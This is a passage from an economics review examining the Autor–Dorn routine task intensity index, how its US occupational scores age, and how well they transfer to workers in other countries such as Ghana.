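Different measures show the decline of routine work fairly consistently. Deming finds it for 1980 to 2012 using the two O\*NET questions. Consoli and colleagues find that over the thirty years from 1980, employment in the least routine quarter of occupations grew on average 41 per cent more than in the most routine quarter. They left out both of Autor and Dorn's routine ratings, set limits and finger dexterity, so their result cannot depend on either.

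The evidence from the advertisements is more mixed. Atalay and colleagues used them to repeat the 2003 analysis by Autor and colleagues, keeping each occupation's tasks fixed and letting only the mix of jobs change. Between 1960 and 2000, Americans moved strongly out of occupations with a lot of routine manual work, as expected. But they moved into occupations with more routine cognitive work, which rose by 7.5 points on the 1960 scale, whereas the DOT ratings had shown a fall of 5.6 points by 1998. So the finding that people left clerical types of work depends on how one measures that work.

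It is less clear that routine work was in the middle. In Haslberger's data, work gets steadily more routine from managers down to labourers, with no cluster in the middle. Deming finds that the loss of routine jobs spread upwards, from low-skilled production work in the 1980s to clerical work in the 1990s and then to occupations as high as the 80th percentile of education after 2000. But many of the "routine" jobs near the top are in engineering, computer science and financial management, which the DOT index would mostly put at the non-routine end.

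Most at risk is the idea that service jobs are a refuge from routine work. Consoli and colleagues use this formula:

RTI = ln( (clerical + manual dexterity) / (mathematics + language) )

This formula adds scores where Autor and Dorn multiply them, which avoids problems with scores near zero, and it leaves out eye-hand-foot coordination. By this measure, average RTI in 1980 was 0.44 for blue-collar occupations, 0.35 for services and 0.19 for clerical occupations. Service workers look more routine than clerks because their jobs need little mathematics or language, and the formula doesn't count the coordination they need to move around a cluttered room.

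The low RTI of cleaners and drivers in the Autor–Dorn index depends heavily on a single rating for coordinating hands and feet. The index is still probably right about cleaners on the economists' definition of routine work. Mihaylov and Tijdens, who judged tasks one by one, also found that elementary occupations, the ISCO group that includes cleaners and labourers, had the most non-routine manual work. Haslberger found these occupations fairly routine, but used questions about repetition and monotony, which are common in cleaning.

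### What does a score from 1977 miss?

Keeping each occupation's score fixed over time can hide a lot of change in routine work. Suppose clerks are 40 per cent of the workforce and have a routine score of 5, while everyone else has a score of 1. The average is 2.6. Thirty years later, clerks are 30 per cent of the workforce and software has reduced the routine content of their work to 3, so the average has fallen by 1.0 to 1.6. A researcher who still gives clerks a 5 gets an average of 2.2, a fall of only 0.4.

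The DOT is little help in measuring how often the tasks within an occupation change. Atalay and colleagues compared the 1977 and 1991 editions and found correlations between 0.87 and 0.98 for the five ratings. Many occupations have essentially the same scores in both editions, which suggests that examiners never updated them. Where the ratings changed, the changes had almost no relation to changes in job advertisements. Autor and colleagues could still use the two editions to test whether tasks changed more where computers spread faster, but the editions cannot show how much American work changed overall.

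Consoli and colleagues covered a longer period by joining the two DOT editions to O\*NET releases from 2002 and 2012. Across the 322 occupations they followed, change within occupations accounted for 37 per cent of the fall in average RTI between 1980 and 2010, movement between occupations in the same industry for 40 per cent, and movement between industries for the rest.

Within-occupation change accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall among clerical workers and nearly all of it among blue-collar workers. These jobs score as the most routine on the Autor–Dorn index, so its highest scores are probably the most out of date.

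Most of the within-occupation change falls in the 1990s, when the source switches from the DOT to O\*NET, which is a reason to be careful with these figures. Consoli and colleagues checked whether the scores jumped at the switch and found a significant difference in the average for only one of the four ratings, clerical work. They also found that RTI fell more in occupations where computer use grew faster, as the theory predicts.

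Even so, the results for managers and professionals look odd. Their work became much less routine in the 1990s, then returned almost to its starting level in the 2000s. Consoli and colleagues suggest that machines may have started to take on translation, legal briefs and diagnosis, or that the measure may be limited for these jobs. The second explanation seems more likely, since managers' tasks rarely change that much and then change back. The thirty-year total is probably more reliable than the figures for each decade, though it too compares a DOT score with an O\*NET one.

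Atalay and colleagues avoid the join by using job advertisements, because employers wrote new ones every week. Between 1950 and 2000, mentions of routine cognitive tasks fell from 1.89 to 0.85 per thousand words, and mentions of routine manual tasks fell from 0.97 to 0.06. They calculated that 88 per cent of the change across all five types of task would have happened even if every occupation had kept its 1950 share of workers. The figure was the same when they used individual job titles instead of official occupations.

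Machinists, for example, used to turn handles to follow a drawing, but as computer-controlled machine tools spread, they had to program the machine. Between the 1980s and the 1990s, routine manual words in advertisements for machinists fell from 5.5 to 3.4 per thousand, while words for analytical work nearly doubled.

Advertisements have their own biases, which mostly overstate change. Employers may stop mentioning a task because every applicant expects it, and the use of fashionable words such as "planning" can grow faster than the amount of planning in jobs. The newspapers were also from New York and Boston and carried relatively few blue-collar vacancies. Atalay and colleagues found that more recent online advertisements from those two cities differed only slightly from those elsewhere. This reduces the concern about location but doesn't address changes in which words are fashionable.

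The two estimates, 37 and 88 per cent, cover different periods and measure different things, so averaging them would not be meaningful. Ratings carried over from one edition to the next understate how much work has changed, and changes in language may overstate it. Still, it is fair to conclude that a large part of the decline happened within occupations, which a fixed score cannot capture. The pace of that decline also varies. In the fifteen older EU members, Haslberger found no consistent fall in routine work within occupations between 2000 and 2015, although the work became more complex in most of them.

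### How much do people with the same job title differ?

The index gives all bookkeepers the same score, although some only enter invoices and others run the finances of a family business. In *Putting Tasks to the Test* (2013), David Autor and Michael Handel asked American workers about their own tasks. They found that tasks differed substantially within occupations as well as between them, and that these differences helped predict who earned more among people in the same occupation.

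In Europe, Haslberger found that only 24 per cent of the variation in routine work was between occupations, and 76 per cent was between workers in the same occupation. The 76 per cent overstates the problem for the Autor–Dorn index, which separates 330 occupations, while Haslberger used 26. Some of it is therefore variation between jobs that the index would separate, such as two kinds of clerk. Some of it is also noise, because two people with identical jobs may disagree about whether the work is monotonous.

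Occupational averages are adequate for estimating the total amount of routine work in a city, because bookkeepers who do more routine work than average offset those who do less. The averages are much less useful for predicting which bookkeepers will lose their jobs.

Occupation scores can also mislead when people sort themselves into different versions of a job. If graduates get the varied bookkeeping posts and everyone else processes invoices, an occupation score will make the two groups' work look more alike than it is. Comparisons between countries have the same problem if the varied posts are more common in one of them. Researchers need surveys of workers in many countries to examine this, such as the surveys from 47 countries used in *Explaining Differences in Routine and Nonroutine Work* (2019).

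### Why does the index predict so well?

Despite these faults, the index served Autor and Dorn's purpose. Commuting zones with more routine work by this measure in 1980 later adopted computers faster and gained more service jobs, and a measure unrelated to routine work would be unlikely to predict both. The examiners also rated the jobs in 1977, before most offices had desktop computers, so the later effects of computers on each job could not have influenced their ratings.

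The economists who selected the ratings already knew that clerical and factory jobs were shrinking. Haslberger suspects that they had a set of supposedly routine occupations in mind and looked for variables to match, and Autor and colleagues did consult average ratings by occupation when choosing. If Haslberger is right, the index might be little more than a roundabout way of identifying clerical and factory jobs. The results of Consoli and colleagues, who used different ratings and a different formula, make this less worrying, though they too chose their ratings with hindsight.

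The index can predict well for a whole labour market even if it is wrong about small occupations such as pharmacists. Random mistakes of this kind tend to make a statistical relationship look weaker, so the true link between routine work and later job growth could be stronger than Autor and Dorn's estimate. The same inference doesn't hold for systematic mistakes, such as scores that become outdated fastest for clerks.

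The index has also become a weaker predictor of job growth. Consoli and colleagues find that the link between an occupation's initial RTI and its later job growth was only about a third as strong in the 2000s as in the 1980s. They used new scores for each decade, so outdated scores cannot explain the decline. Routine work itself seems to have become a poorer guide to which American jobs would shrink. A researcher who applies the 1977 scores to recent years therefore has to deal with both outdated scores and this weaker link.

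## How is a US index applied to workers in other countries?

To use the Autor–Dorn index abroad, researchers have to match US occupation codes to the codes in another country's labour force survey. This takes several steps, and each can make the scores less precise. Even if the match is perfect, researchers have to assume that people with the same job title do the same tasks in both countries.

### From US census codes to a national survey

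Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014), in *Explaining Job Polarization*, worked out a route for Europe that makes a good model. They studied employment in 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010. Their main source, the European Union Labour Force Survey, uses ISCO-88, the 1988 version of the international classification, and gives only the first two digits of each code. The Autor–Dorn scores belong to US census occupations, so Goos and colleagues used three crosswalks in a row:

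US census occupations → SOC → ISCO-08 → two-digit ISCO-88

SOC is the Standard Occupational Classification used across US government agencies. The German data came from social security records with German occupation codes, which needed three crosswalks of their own.

Goos and colleagues kept 21 of the 26 two-digit occupation groups in the survey. They dropped legislators and senior officials, two groups of teachers and two groups of farm workers because the data were incomplete or looked unreliable. They then rescaled the RTI scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the remaining groups. A score of 1 means that an occupation is one standard deviation more routine than the average of these 21 groups, so it is not comparable with a score of 1 in a study that covers other occupations.

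Crosswalks are rarely one-to-one, so researchers have to decide what to do when a code has several matches. Gradín and Schotte (2020) faced this problem in *Implications of the changing nature of work for employment and inequality*, which uses Ghana's national living standards survey. The 2005/06 round uses three-digit ISCO-88 codes, while the 2012/13 and 2016/17 rounds use four-digit ISCO-08 codes. They converted the newer codes to the older system with tables from the International Labour Organization. When a new code matched several old ones, they chose the old code with the most Ghanaian workers in 2005/06. They could then attach scores from the 2003 release of O\*NET.

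Choosing the dominant match is simple, but it misplaces some workers. If 60 per cent of the people in a new code belong in one old category and 40 per cent in another, the 40 per cent get the wrong score. In this case the effect seems small, since Gradín and Schotte found similar trends when they left the two later rounds in ISCO-08. The rounds before 2005/06 have two-digit codes from a 1968 version of ISCO. Gradín and Schotte did not use them because matching them would have lost too much detail.

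Mixing up the versions of ISCO is a more serious mistake, and an easy one to make. Code 523 covers stall and market salespersons in ISCO-88 but cashiers and ticket clerks in ISCO-08. Cashiers are among the ten most routine occupations on the Autor–Dorn index, so a researcher who used the wrong version would classify a country's market traders as some of its most routine workers.

Crosswalks can also bring in another region's mix of jobs. *The global distribution of routine and non-routine work* (Lewandowski, Park and Schotte, 2020) scored workers in 87 countries with about three quarters of the world's employment. It converted the scores to ISCO-88 with a crosswalk based on a survey of working conditions in Europe. If a code covers different jobs in India than in Italy, a crosswalk like this cannot account for the difference.

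### What broad occupational groups hide

The Autor–Dorn index separates 330 occupations, but most international studies use far fewer. In *The Exposure to Routinization*, Das and Hilgenstock (2018) calculated average RTI for 160 countries, using data from 1960 to 2015. Many of their censuses and surveys gave only one-digit occupation codes, so they worked with groups such as "clerical support workers" or "plant and machine operators".

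Lo Bello, Sanchez Puerta and Winkler (2019) also used one-digit groups in *From Ghana to America*. They had about 600 household surveys, and many countries use their own occupational categories, which are hard to match to detailed ISCO codes. They also wanted to compare the US scores with scores from surveys of workers in developing countries, which were too small to support finer groups.

The US average for a broad occupation group can be wrong for another country even if each job in the group involves the same tasks in both. Suppose a group contains only cashiers, who score 1, and waiters, who score −1. In the United States 70 per cent of the group are cashiers, so its average is 0.4. In a poorer country only 20 per cent are cashiers, so the true average is −0.6, and a researcher who uses the US average is wrong by a full point. Researchers who use broad groups therefore have to assume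 that the tasks in each job and the mix of jobs in each group are the same as in the United States.

Because RTI uses logarithms, averaging the RTIs of several occupations can also give a different result from averaging their task scores first and then calculating RTI. For example, a group might contain two occupations of equal size, one with scores of 4 for routine, 1 for manual and 1 for abstract work, and the other with 4 on all three. Their RTIs are ln 4, or 1.39, and ln(4/16), or −1.39, which average to zero. If a researcher averages the task scores first, the group has 4 for routine and 2.5 for each of the others, and its RTI is ln(4/6.25), or −0.45.

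Lo Bello and colleagues found that the level of detail made little difference to their US scores for four of their five kinds of task. It made more difference for routine cognitive work, which includes much of what clerks do and is central to most versions of RTI.

### The identical-occupations assumption

Suppose a researcher has solved all these problems and has the right US score for every occupation. Using it abroad still requires the identical-occupations assumption, which is that an occupation has the same task content in every country as in the United States. Let r(j, c) be the true score of occupation j in country c. The assumption is then

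r(j, c) = r(j, US) for every occupation j and every country c

Now let s(j, c) be the share of country c's workers who are in occupation j. The country's true average is the sum of s(j, c) × r(j, c) over all occupations. The researcher calculates the sum of s(j, c) × r(j, US) instead, so the error is

true average − estimated average = sum over j of s(j, c) × [ r(j, c) − r(j, US) ]

An invented country with only two occupations shows how this works:

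| Occupation | Share of workers | US score | True local score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 20% | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Operators | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With US scores, the average is 0.2 × (−1.0) + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.44. The true average is 0.2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.56. The US scores understate the average by 0.12, entirely because the professionals' work is more routine than that of their American counterparts.

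The formula weights each mistake in an occupation's score by that occupation's share of the workforce. If professionals were 2 per cent of the workforce, the same mistake about them would change the average by only 0.012. Mistakes in opposite directions can also cancel out, so the average can be right even when the scores of individual occupations are wrong. But they won't cancel out if the economy differs from the American one in a way that makes most scores too high or most scores too low.

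We can expect such differences because, as Lewandowski and colleagues explain, economic theory implies that employers assign tasks according to workers' skills and the available technology. If clerks are cheap and software is expensive, for example, a bank may pay people to do sums that a computer would do in the US. Trade may also lead poorer countries to specialise in routine tasks. But Lo Bello and colleagues note that factory work may involve more routine manual tasks in rich countries, where there is more machinery, and more non-routine manual tasks in poor ones. Surveys of workers find large differences within occupations, and *Global Divergence in the De-routinization of Jobs* (2022) links them to technology, skills and globalisation.

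Das and Hilgenstock defend the assumption by separating how easily a task could be automated from whether anyone has automated it. They argue that babysitting is inherently hard to automate and assembly-line work inherently easy, whatever the country. That is plausible for tasks, at least over the quarter-century they study. They concede that it may not hold over longer periods, citing driving, which once seemed among the least routine kinds of work. But the index scores occupations, not tasks. Even if adding up figures is equally easy to automate in Accra and Chicago, an accountant in Accra may spend much more of the day doing it.

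Goos and colleagues tested the assumption indirectly. They ranked the 21 occupational groups in each country by average wage and by education, then compared the rankings between countries. The correlations between pairs of countries ranged from 0.79 to 0.98 for wages and from 0.75 to 0.99 for education. So the same occupations tend to be well paid, and to employ educated people, throughout Western Europe. This makes it more likely that each occupation involves similar tasks in different countries, but it is weak evidence about how routine those tasks are, because accountants can earn more than labourers in two countries while doing quite different work in each.

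Goos and colleagues also chose not to apply the US scores to countries that joined the EU from 2004 onward, such as Poland and Hungary. This was partly because the remaining countries had longer data series, and partly because they suspected that the newer members differed more in access to technology and in the effects of offshoring. Applying the scores to countries such as Ghana and Bolivia must be even more doubtful.

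### Levels, rankings and changes

The assumption causes more error in some uses of the US scores than in others. Researchers use the scores to compare average RTI between countries, to rank occupations within one country, and to follow a country's average over time.

A comparison of two countries' averages is accurate only if the errors in them are about equal, because equal errors cancel out when one average is subtracted from the other. Suppose the invented country has a richer neighbour with 40 per cent professionals and 60 per cent operators, where the US scores are exactly right. The neighbour's average is 0.08. With US scores, the gap between the two countries is 0.44 − 0.08 = 0.36, but the true gap is 0.56 − 0.08 = 0.48. The US scores understate the gap by a quarter, and they would understate it to some degree in any similar comparison where errors like these are larger in the poorer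 country.

Lo Bello and colleagues found that US scores make routine cognitive work look more common in richer countries than in poorer ones, while scores from workers in developing countries show the opposite.

Ranking occupations within a country is much less demanding, since only the order has to be right. In the example, operators are more routine than professionals with either set of scores, although the US score for professionals is off by 0.6. This is probably why US scores worked fairly well for Goos and colleagues, who mainly wanted to know which occupations were shrinking. In one of their estimates, which allows for changes in each industry's output and costs, hours worked grew about 0.9 percentage points a year more slowly in occupations with an RTI one standard deviation higher. The effect had the same sign in all three groups of countries, but ranged from about 0.5 points in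 a central group including France and Germany to 1.3 in a northern group including Sweden and Britain. A regression like this uses the distances between scores as well as their order, so it relies on the assumption somewhat more than a ranking does.

Tracking change is more complicated. When researchers keep the scores fixed, the estimated change is

sum over j of [ change in s(j, c) ] × r(j, US)

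Occupation shares always add up to one, so if every US score is wrong by the same amount, the error cancels out of the change in average RTI. The US scores only need to give the right difference between the occupations people leave and the ones they enter. Suppose professionals in the invented country rise from 20 to 30 per cent of workers. With US scores, average RTI falls by 0.18, from 0.44 to 0.26. The true drop is 0.12, from 0.56 to 0.44. The US scores exaggerate the drop by half because they exaggerate the difference between professionals and operators.

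Fixed scores also leave out changes in tasks within occupations, which were large in the United States. In one version of their analysis, Lewandowski and colleagues updated the scores by blending the 2003 and 2017 releases of O\*NET, giving the later one more weight each year. But this assumes that work in every country changed as it did in the United States over those years. If offices in a poorer country computerised later or more slowly, updated US scores could be less accurate than fixed ones.

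### Street sellers

Street sellers show how the scores for a small American occupation can distort results for a whole country. Autor and Dorn put door-to-door and street sellers among the ten least routine low-skill occupations. O\*NET also groups them in a single occupation, *Door-to-Door Sales Workers, News and Street Vendors, and Related Workers*. It scores 89.5 out of 100 for selling to or influencing others and 81.5 for establishing and maintaining relationships. The usual O\*NET measure of non-routine interpersonal work includes the relationships item, so a high rating makes the job look less routine.

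These ratings seem reasonable for someone who sells replacement windows door to door, but a crosswalk applies them to a much wider range of workers. Singulariki, a website that profiles occupations, uses a published but approximate crosswalk to match this one US occupation to four in ISCO-08: door-to-door salespersons, stall and market salespersons, street food salespersons, and street vendors who sell other goods. A woman with a tomato stall in Accra may therefore get a score based partly on ratings for American door-to-door salespeople.

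WIEGO, a research and advocacy network for informal workers, reports that market traders made up 39 per cent of employed women and 10 per cent of employed men in urban Ghana in 2015. Market traders and street vendors together made up 29 per cent of all urban employment. If the US score for these workers were one point too low, the average for urban Ghana would be 0.29 points too low.

Researchers who rely on published tables may not notice the problem. Labour force surveys often collect the data needed to identify these workers, according to WIEGO's *Street Vendors and Market Traders*, but statistical offices generally leave the workers out of standard tables. Definitions of street vending also vary. WIEGO's *Statistical Brief N21* (2020), on Ghana, counts door-to-door sellers as street vendors but puts all traders in designated markets in a separate category.

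The right score for traders is less clear. In surveys of workers from 46 countries, Lewandowski and colleagues found that service and sales workers had slightly more routine jobs than clerks, whereas O\*NET scores rate their jobs as much less routine than clerks' jobs. But this group also includes waiters, hairdressers and guards, so the result isn't specifically about traders. The survey scores may also partly reflect how little reading, supervising and presenting these jobs involve, rather than how closely workers follow rules. A trader who haggles, decides what to stock and judges which customers can have credit is doing non-routine work by the economists' definition, but another trader's work may be routine, such as selling the same sachets of water at the same price all day.

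Stall and market salespersons in Ghana appear to be a very mixed group, judging by their earnings. Gradín and Schotte found that they made up 21.1 per cent of the country's employees and non-farm self-employed workers in 2016/17. The Gini index of their earnings, which runs from 0 (everyone earns the same) to 100 (one person earns everything), was 63.4, compared with 56.6 for all workers in the sample. A single score, whether American or Ghanaian, is therefore unlikely to describe all these people well.

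### Farmers and the self-employed

Farming is an even larger part of the problem. Das and Hilgenstock report that farmers are among the least routine occupations on the Autor–Dorn index, along with firefighters and kindergarten teachers. An American farmer typically drives machinery and runs a business, so a low RTI score makes sense. Many farmers in poorer countries work a small plot by hand, and the same score may not fit them.

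In Ghana, 53 per cent of workers were in skilled agricultural, forestry and fishery occupations in 2005/06, and 42 per cent were in 2016/17. The RTI score given to these occupations therefore affects the national average more than any other score. It also affects the trend, because farming is scored as the least routine occupation, so workers who leave it for almost any other occupation raise average RTI.

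The farm score also depends heavily on the formula. Gradín and Schotte left non-routine manual tasks out of their version of RTI because earlier studies had found the measure of these tasks hard to interpret. With this formula and O\*NET scores, average RTI in 2005/06 was 0.33 for all Ghanaian workers and 0.34 for employees and the non-farm self-employed combined. The remaining workers, mostly farmers, must therefore have averaged about the same. So a single change to the formula can move about half of a country's workforce from the non-routine extreme to the middle.

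Many researchers avoid the problem by leaving farmers out. This makes little difference in Western Europe, where Goos and colleagues report qualitatively the same results with and without the occupations they dropped. In *Technology, Skills, and Globalisation* (2019), Lewandowski, Park and colleagues leave out skilled farm workers in all countries because most of their surveys from poorer countries cover only towns and cities. The resulting averages describe non-farm work, so they exclude a large share of the population in a country like Ghana.

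Lo Bello and colleagues also excluded agriculture, then added it back to their US-based scores as a check. They describe the results as very similar, and rising internet use still went with falling routine cognitive work. But adding agriculture changed one of their main findings, that countries with growing exports gained routine work. The estimate for routine cognitive work fell from 0.163 to 0.007, while the estimate for routine manual work more than doubled. Excluding agriculture can therefore change which kind of routine work appears to grow with trade.

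Self-employment causes a different kind of error, because ISCO codes describe the type of work and not whether someone has an employer. In 2016/17 only 30 per cent of Ghanaian workers were paid employees. About 48 per cent worked for themselves without employing anyone, roughly half of them in farming, and 18 per cent were unpaid family workers. In Western Europe, unpaid family workers were so few that Goos and colleagues could drop them without affecting their results.

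A self-employed dressmaker may sew like a factory machinist, but also has to buy cloth, agree prices and chase customers for payment. If the US score comes mostly from factory employees, it probably overstates how routine the dressmaker's work is. The error for the professionals in the invented country is in the opposite direction, so it's hard to predict the direction of the total error without asking people what they do.

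### Why borrow US scores at all?

Researchers apply the US index to other countries mainly because they lack alternatives. *Technology, Skills, and Globalisation* explains that other countries have not systematically collected information on occupational tasks like that in the DOT and O\*NET. Some rich countries are exceptions. Italy has run an occupational survey modelled on O\*NET, and Germany's Federal Employment Agency maintains an occupational database called BERUFENET. China is a partial exception among middle-income countries. A 2016 survey of about 15,000 people there included questions about tasks, but it covered only six large cities. In 2020 Lewandowski, Park and Schotte still had no suitable survey for Argentina, Bangladesh, Brazil, India, Nigeria or South Africa.

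US scores also cover occupations in far more detail than most surveys of workers can. A typical STEP survey has around 3,000 respondents, and not all of them have jobs. Across 300 occupations, there would be an average of fewer than ten workers in each, and many occupations would have none. For a narrowly defined occupation, a researcher may have to choose between a US score that is precise but possibly wrong for the country and a local score based on a handful of people. The US score may well be the better choice if the country is similar to the US.

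Some direct evidence supports using US scores to rank occupations in richer countries. In 2012 Michael Handel compared O\*NET measures with national skill surveys in some OECD countries and found high correlations, as Lewandowski, Hardy and colleagues report in slides on the global distribution of routine work. These correlations don't show that jobs in those countries are as routine on average as American ones, because they would be just as high if every job were more routine than its American equivalent by the same amount.

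The slides also compare O\*NET scores with the answers of workers in richer and poorer countries. The two agree less well as GDP per capita falls, so US scores seem to fit least well in the poorest countries, where researchers have the fewest alternatives. The match is imperfect even in the United States, where the correlations across three-digit occupations range from 0.55 to 0.77, so some of the disagreement elsewhere must come from how the surveys measure tasks. But that alone would not explain why the match gets worse in poorer countries.

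## Do workers in the same occupation do the same tasks in richer and poorer countries?

Managers, professionals and technicians in poorer countries do more routine work, relative to their other work, than people with the same occupation codes in the United States. Tasks in other occupations also vary between countries, but mostly in ways that have little to do with how rich the country is. These findings come from *Technology, Skills, and Globalization* (Lewandowski, Park and colleagues, 2022), which scored workers in 47 countries by their own answers about their jobs. An accountant's score in Ghana therefore doesn't depend on what accountants do in the United States, which allows a direct test of the assumption that people in the same occupation do the same tasks everywhere. The detailed results are in a working-paper version from January 2021.

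### Asking workers in 47 countries

The data come from PIAAC for 37 of the countries and from STEP for nine. China's data come from the 2016 survey of six large cities, which used STEP's questions about tasks. The poorest countries in the sample are Kenya, Ghana, Laos and Bolivia. The results for Ghana and the other STEP countries cover only non-farm work in towns, and Indonesia's sample covers only Jakarta.

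PIAAC usually asks how often a worker does something, with five possible answers from "never" to "every day", while STEP often asks for a yes or a no. To combine the two, Lewandowski and colleagues turned most of the PIAAC answers into a yes or a no. For example, someone who reads professional journals at work at least once a month counts as a yes. The researchers also corrected the answers of STEP respondents who said both that they supervised other people and that they worked alone, counting them as supervising nobody.

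Other researchers had picked survey questions by judgement, but Lewandowski and colleagues used a computer search. They scored the American PIAAC respondents using different combinations of questions and cutoffs, averaged the scores by occupation, and checked how closely the averages matched Acemoglu and Autor's O\*NET measures for the same occupations. They tried more than 150,000 combinations for analytical work and almost 5,000 for routine cognitive work. They chose from the few that matched best, with some preference for cutoffs that gave similar results in PIAAC and STEP.

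| Measure | A worker scores higher for | Correlation with O\*NET across US occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytical | Solving problems that take at least 30 minutes of thought; reading newspapers or magazines; reading professional journals; programming | 0.77 |
| Non-routine interpersonal | Supervising others; giving speeches or presentations | 0.72 |
| Routine cognitive | Being unable to change the order of tasks; filling in forms; never giving speeches or presentations | 0.55 |
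| Manual | Working physically for long periods | 0.74 |

Analytical and interpersonal work together make up what the Autor–Dorn index calls abstract work.

A survey measure fitted to O\*NET can still be used to test whether O\*NET holds in other countries. O\*NET describes American jobs, so the survey measure should match it in America. If the two match there but differ in Ghana, the likely reason is that Ghanaian jobs are different. The drawback is that the survey measure relies on O\*NET's definition of routine work, including any faults in it.

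The match is weakest for routine cognitive work, which matters most here. Its correlation of 0.55 is close to the best that thousands of combinations of survey questions could produce. O\*NET includes questions on how important it is to be exact and to repeat the same tasks, but neither question appears in both PIAAC and STEP. The surveys therefore measure problem-solving better than following rules.

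### A formula without manual work

Lewandowski and colleagues combine three of the four measures into an RTI score for each worker:

RTI = ln(routine cognitive) − ln( (analytical + interpersonal) / 2 )

The scores are shifted before taking logarithms so that none is zero or negative. Routine task intensity (RTI) is then rescaled so that the average American worker scores 0 and a score of 1 is one US standard deviation above that average.

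Suppose two accountants both have a routine score of 2. The one in Chicago scores 3 for analytical and 1 for interpersonal work, which average 2, so the RTI before rescaling is ln 2 − ln 2 = 0. The one in Accra scores 1.5 and 0.5, which average 1, so the RTI is ln 2 − ln 1 = 0.69. Both do the same amount of routine work, but the accountant in Accra has a higher RTI because they do less analytical and interpersonal work.

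Averaging the two non-routine scores makes this formula less erratic than Autor and Dorn's, which in effect multiplies the manual score by the abstract one. With averaging, a high score for solving problems can offset a low score for supervising others, though a worker who does neither still gets a very high RTI.

The formula leaves out manual work for two reasons. The surveys share only one question about it, on physical effort, which does not distinguish routine from non-routine manual work. They also ask about physical effort differently. PIAAC asks how often people work physically for a long period, while STEP asks them to rate how physically demanding their work is from 1 to 10. STEP respondents got lower manual scores than similar PIAAC respondents, even after Lewandowski and colleagues adjusted for literacy and national income. After the same adjustments, the three cognitive measures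 showed no such gap.

Leaving out manual work seems to distort the measure less than one might expect. Machine operators and assemblers still rank as highly routine, as they do with O\*NET scores that include routine manual tasks. They presumably do so because they read little at work, seldom supervise anyone and cannot choose the order of their tasks.

### How big are the differences between countries?

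In the 16 low- and middle-income countries, average RTI is 0.45, almost half a US standard deviation above the US average. It is 0.28 in 13 less wealthy high-income countries, including Poland, Chile and South Korea, and 0.01 in the 16 richest countries besides the United States. Some countries are well above their group's average. China's RTI is 0.76, according to *Technology, Globalization, Skills, and the Task Content of Jobs in China* (Park, 2021), slides by one of the study's co-authors.

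Countries look more alike when RTI is based on O\*NET scores than when it is based on country-specific survey data. The standard deviation of the national averages is 0.19 with O\*NET and 0.27 with the survey data. GDP per capita also accounts for less of the variation in these averages with O\*NET, about a quarter compared with about half with the survey data.

These figures probably understate the contrast. Both are in US standard deviations, but O\*NET gives everyone in an occupation the same score, so its standard deviation reflects only differences between occupations. The survey's standard deviation also includes differences between people in the same occupation, which account for 65 to 70 per cent of the variation in the three cognitive measures among American workers. One unit on the survey scale is therefore a bigger difference in work than one unit on the O\*NET scale.

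Poorer countries have a high RTI mainly because their workers do less non-routine work. Analytical and interpersonal work are both much more common in richer countries, and the gap between the highest and lowest national averages is about one US standard deviation. Routine cognitive work is most common in central and eastern Europe, and least common in the poorest countries and some of the richest, such as the Nordic countries and Japan. Ghana's high RTI therefore reflects how few people in its towns supervise, present, read reports or work on long problems, rather than a large number of clerks following procedures.

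### Which occupations differ with income?

The table shows how RTI within each broad occupational group changes with GDP per capita. The last column is the share of the variation between countries that the fitted trend accounts for.

| Occupational group | Pattern as countries get richer | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Less routine | 44% |
| Professionals | Less routine | 24% |
| Technicians | Less routine | 20% |
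| Clerical workers | No relationship | 5% |
| Service and sales workers | Less routine | 19% |
| Craft workers | More routine, then less | 13% |
| Machine operators and assemblers | More routine, then less | 8% |
| Elementary occupations | No relationship | 1% |

The pattern is clearest for managers. A manager in a poor country may run a small shop with two assistants, give no presentations and read no reports, while a manager in a rich country may spend most of the week doing both. They have the same one-digit occupation code, and O\*NET would give both a low RTI. Managers, professionals and technicians do most of a country's abstract work, so US scores are least reliable for the jobs that should lower average RTI.

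Lewandowski and colleagues say that how routine the work is in middle- and low-skilled occupations has no systematic relationship with a country's income. That is fair for clerks, labourers and factory workers, but less so for service and sales workers, whose work is less routine in richer countries. The relationship is about as close for them as for technicians. Readers can miss this pattern if they rely on the general statement about middle-skilled jobs, even though service and sales workers include shop assistants and market traders and so are one of the largest groups in many poor countries.

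Clerks' work differs between countries by roughly as much as professionals' work does. The standard deviation of country averages is between 0.22 and 0.28 in every group. But the differences among clerks show no trend with income, which makes them harder to correct. A researcher could perhaps raise the US score for professionals by an amount that depends on GDP per capita, but there is no such rule for clerks.

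*Task-Biased Technology Adoption Across Countries* (Carlini and Cesana, 2025) finds less routine work in richer countries in every occupational group, so it does not show this split between occupations. It uses PIAAC survey data from 35 countries and a different measure.

### Can US scores still rank occupations?

Lewandowski and colleagues ranked two-digit occupations within each country, once by the survey RTI and once by the O\*NET version. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.7 to 0.8 in the richest countries and 0.4 to 0.5 in the poorest.

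If the scores have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a rank correlation of 0.75 means that the two measures agree on which of two randomly chosen occupations is more routine nearly four times out of five. With a correlation of 0.45, they agree about two times out of three, which is not much better than the one in two expected by chance.

Most of the poorer countries have smaller samples, which makes their occupational averages noisier and could lower the correlation a little. But the drop from the richest to the poorest countries is large, which weakens the case for using US scores to identify routine jobs in poor countries.

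### Is it the questions or the countries?

The survey measures use different questions from O\*NET and are based on answers from workers in the country concerned. If countries look less alike in the survey data only because PIAAC and STEP include questions about newspapers and presentations, the result is little evidence for or against the assumption that an occupation involves the same tasks in every country.

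Lewandowski and colleagues separated the two explanations with a third set of scores. They averaged American workers' survey answers by detailed occupation and assigned these averages to workers in all 47 countries. The new scores are based on the same questions as the country-specific ones but keep the assumption that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere.

| Scores | Questions | Whose work they describe |
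|---|---|---|
| O\*NET | O\*NET | Americans' |
| US survey averages | PIAAC | Americans' |
| Country-specific | PIAAC and STEP | Each country's own workers' |

The US survey averages follow the O\*NET scores much more closely than they follow the country-specific scores. If the choice of questions explained the difference between those two sets of scores, the US averages would resemble the country-specific scores. The difference therefore comes from asking local workers, which is strong evidence against the assumption that workers in the same occupation do the same tasks in every country. The test cannot rule out that people in different countries answer the same question differently, a problem for any survey of this kind.

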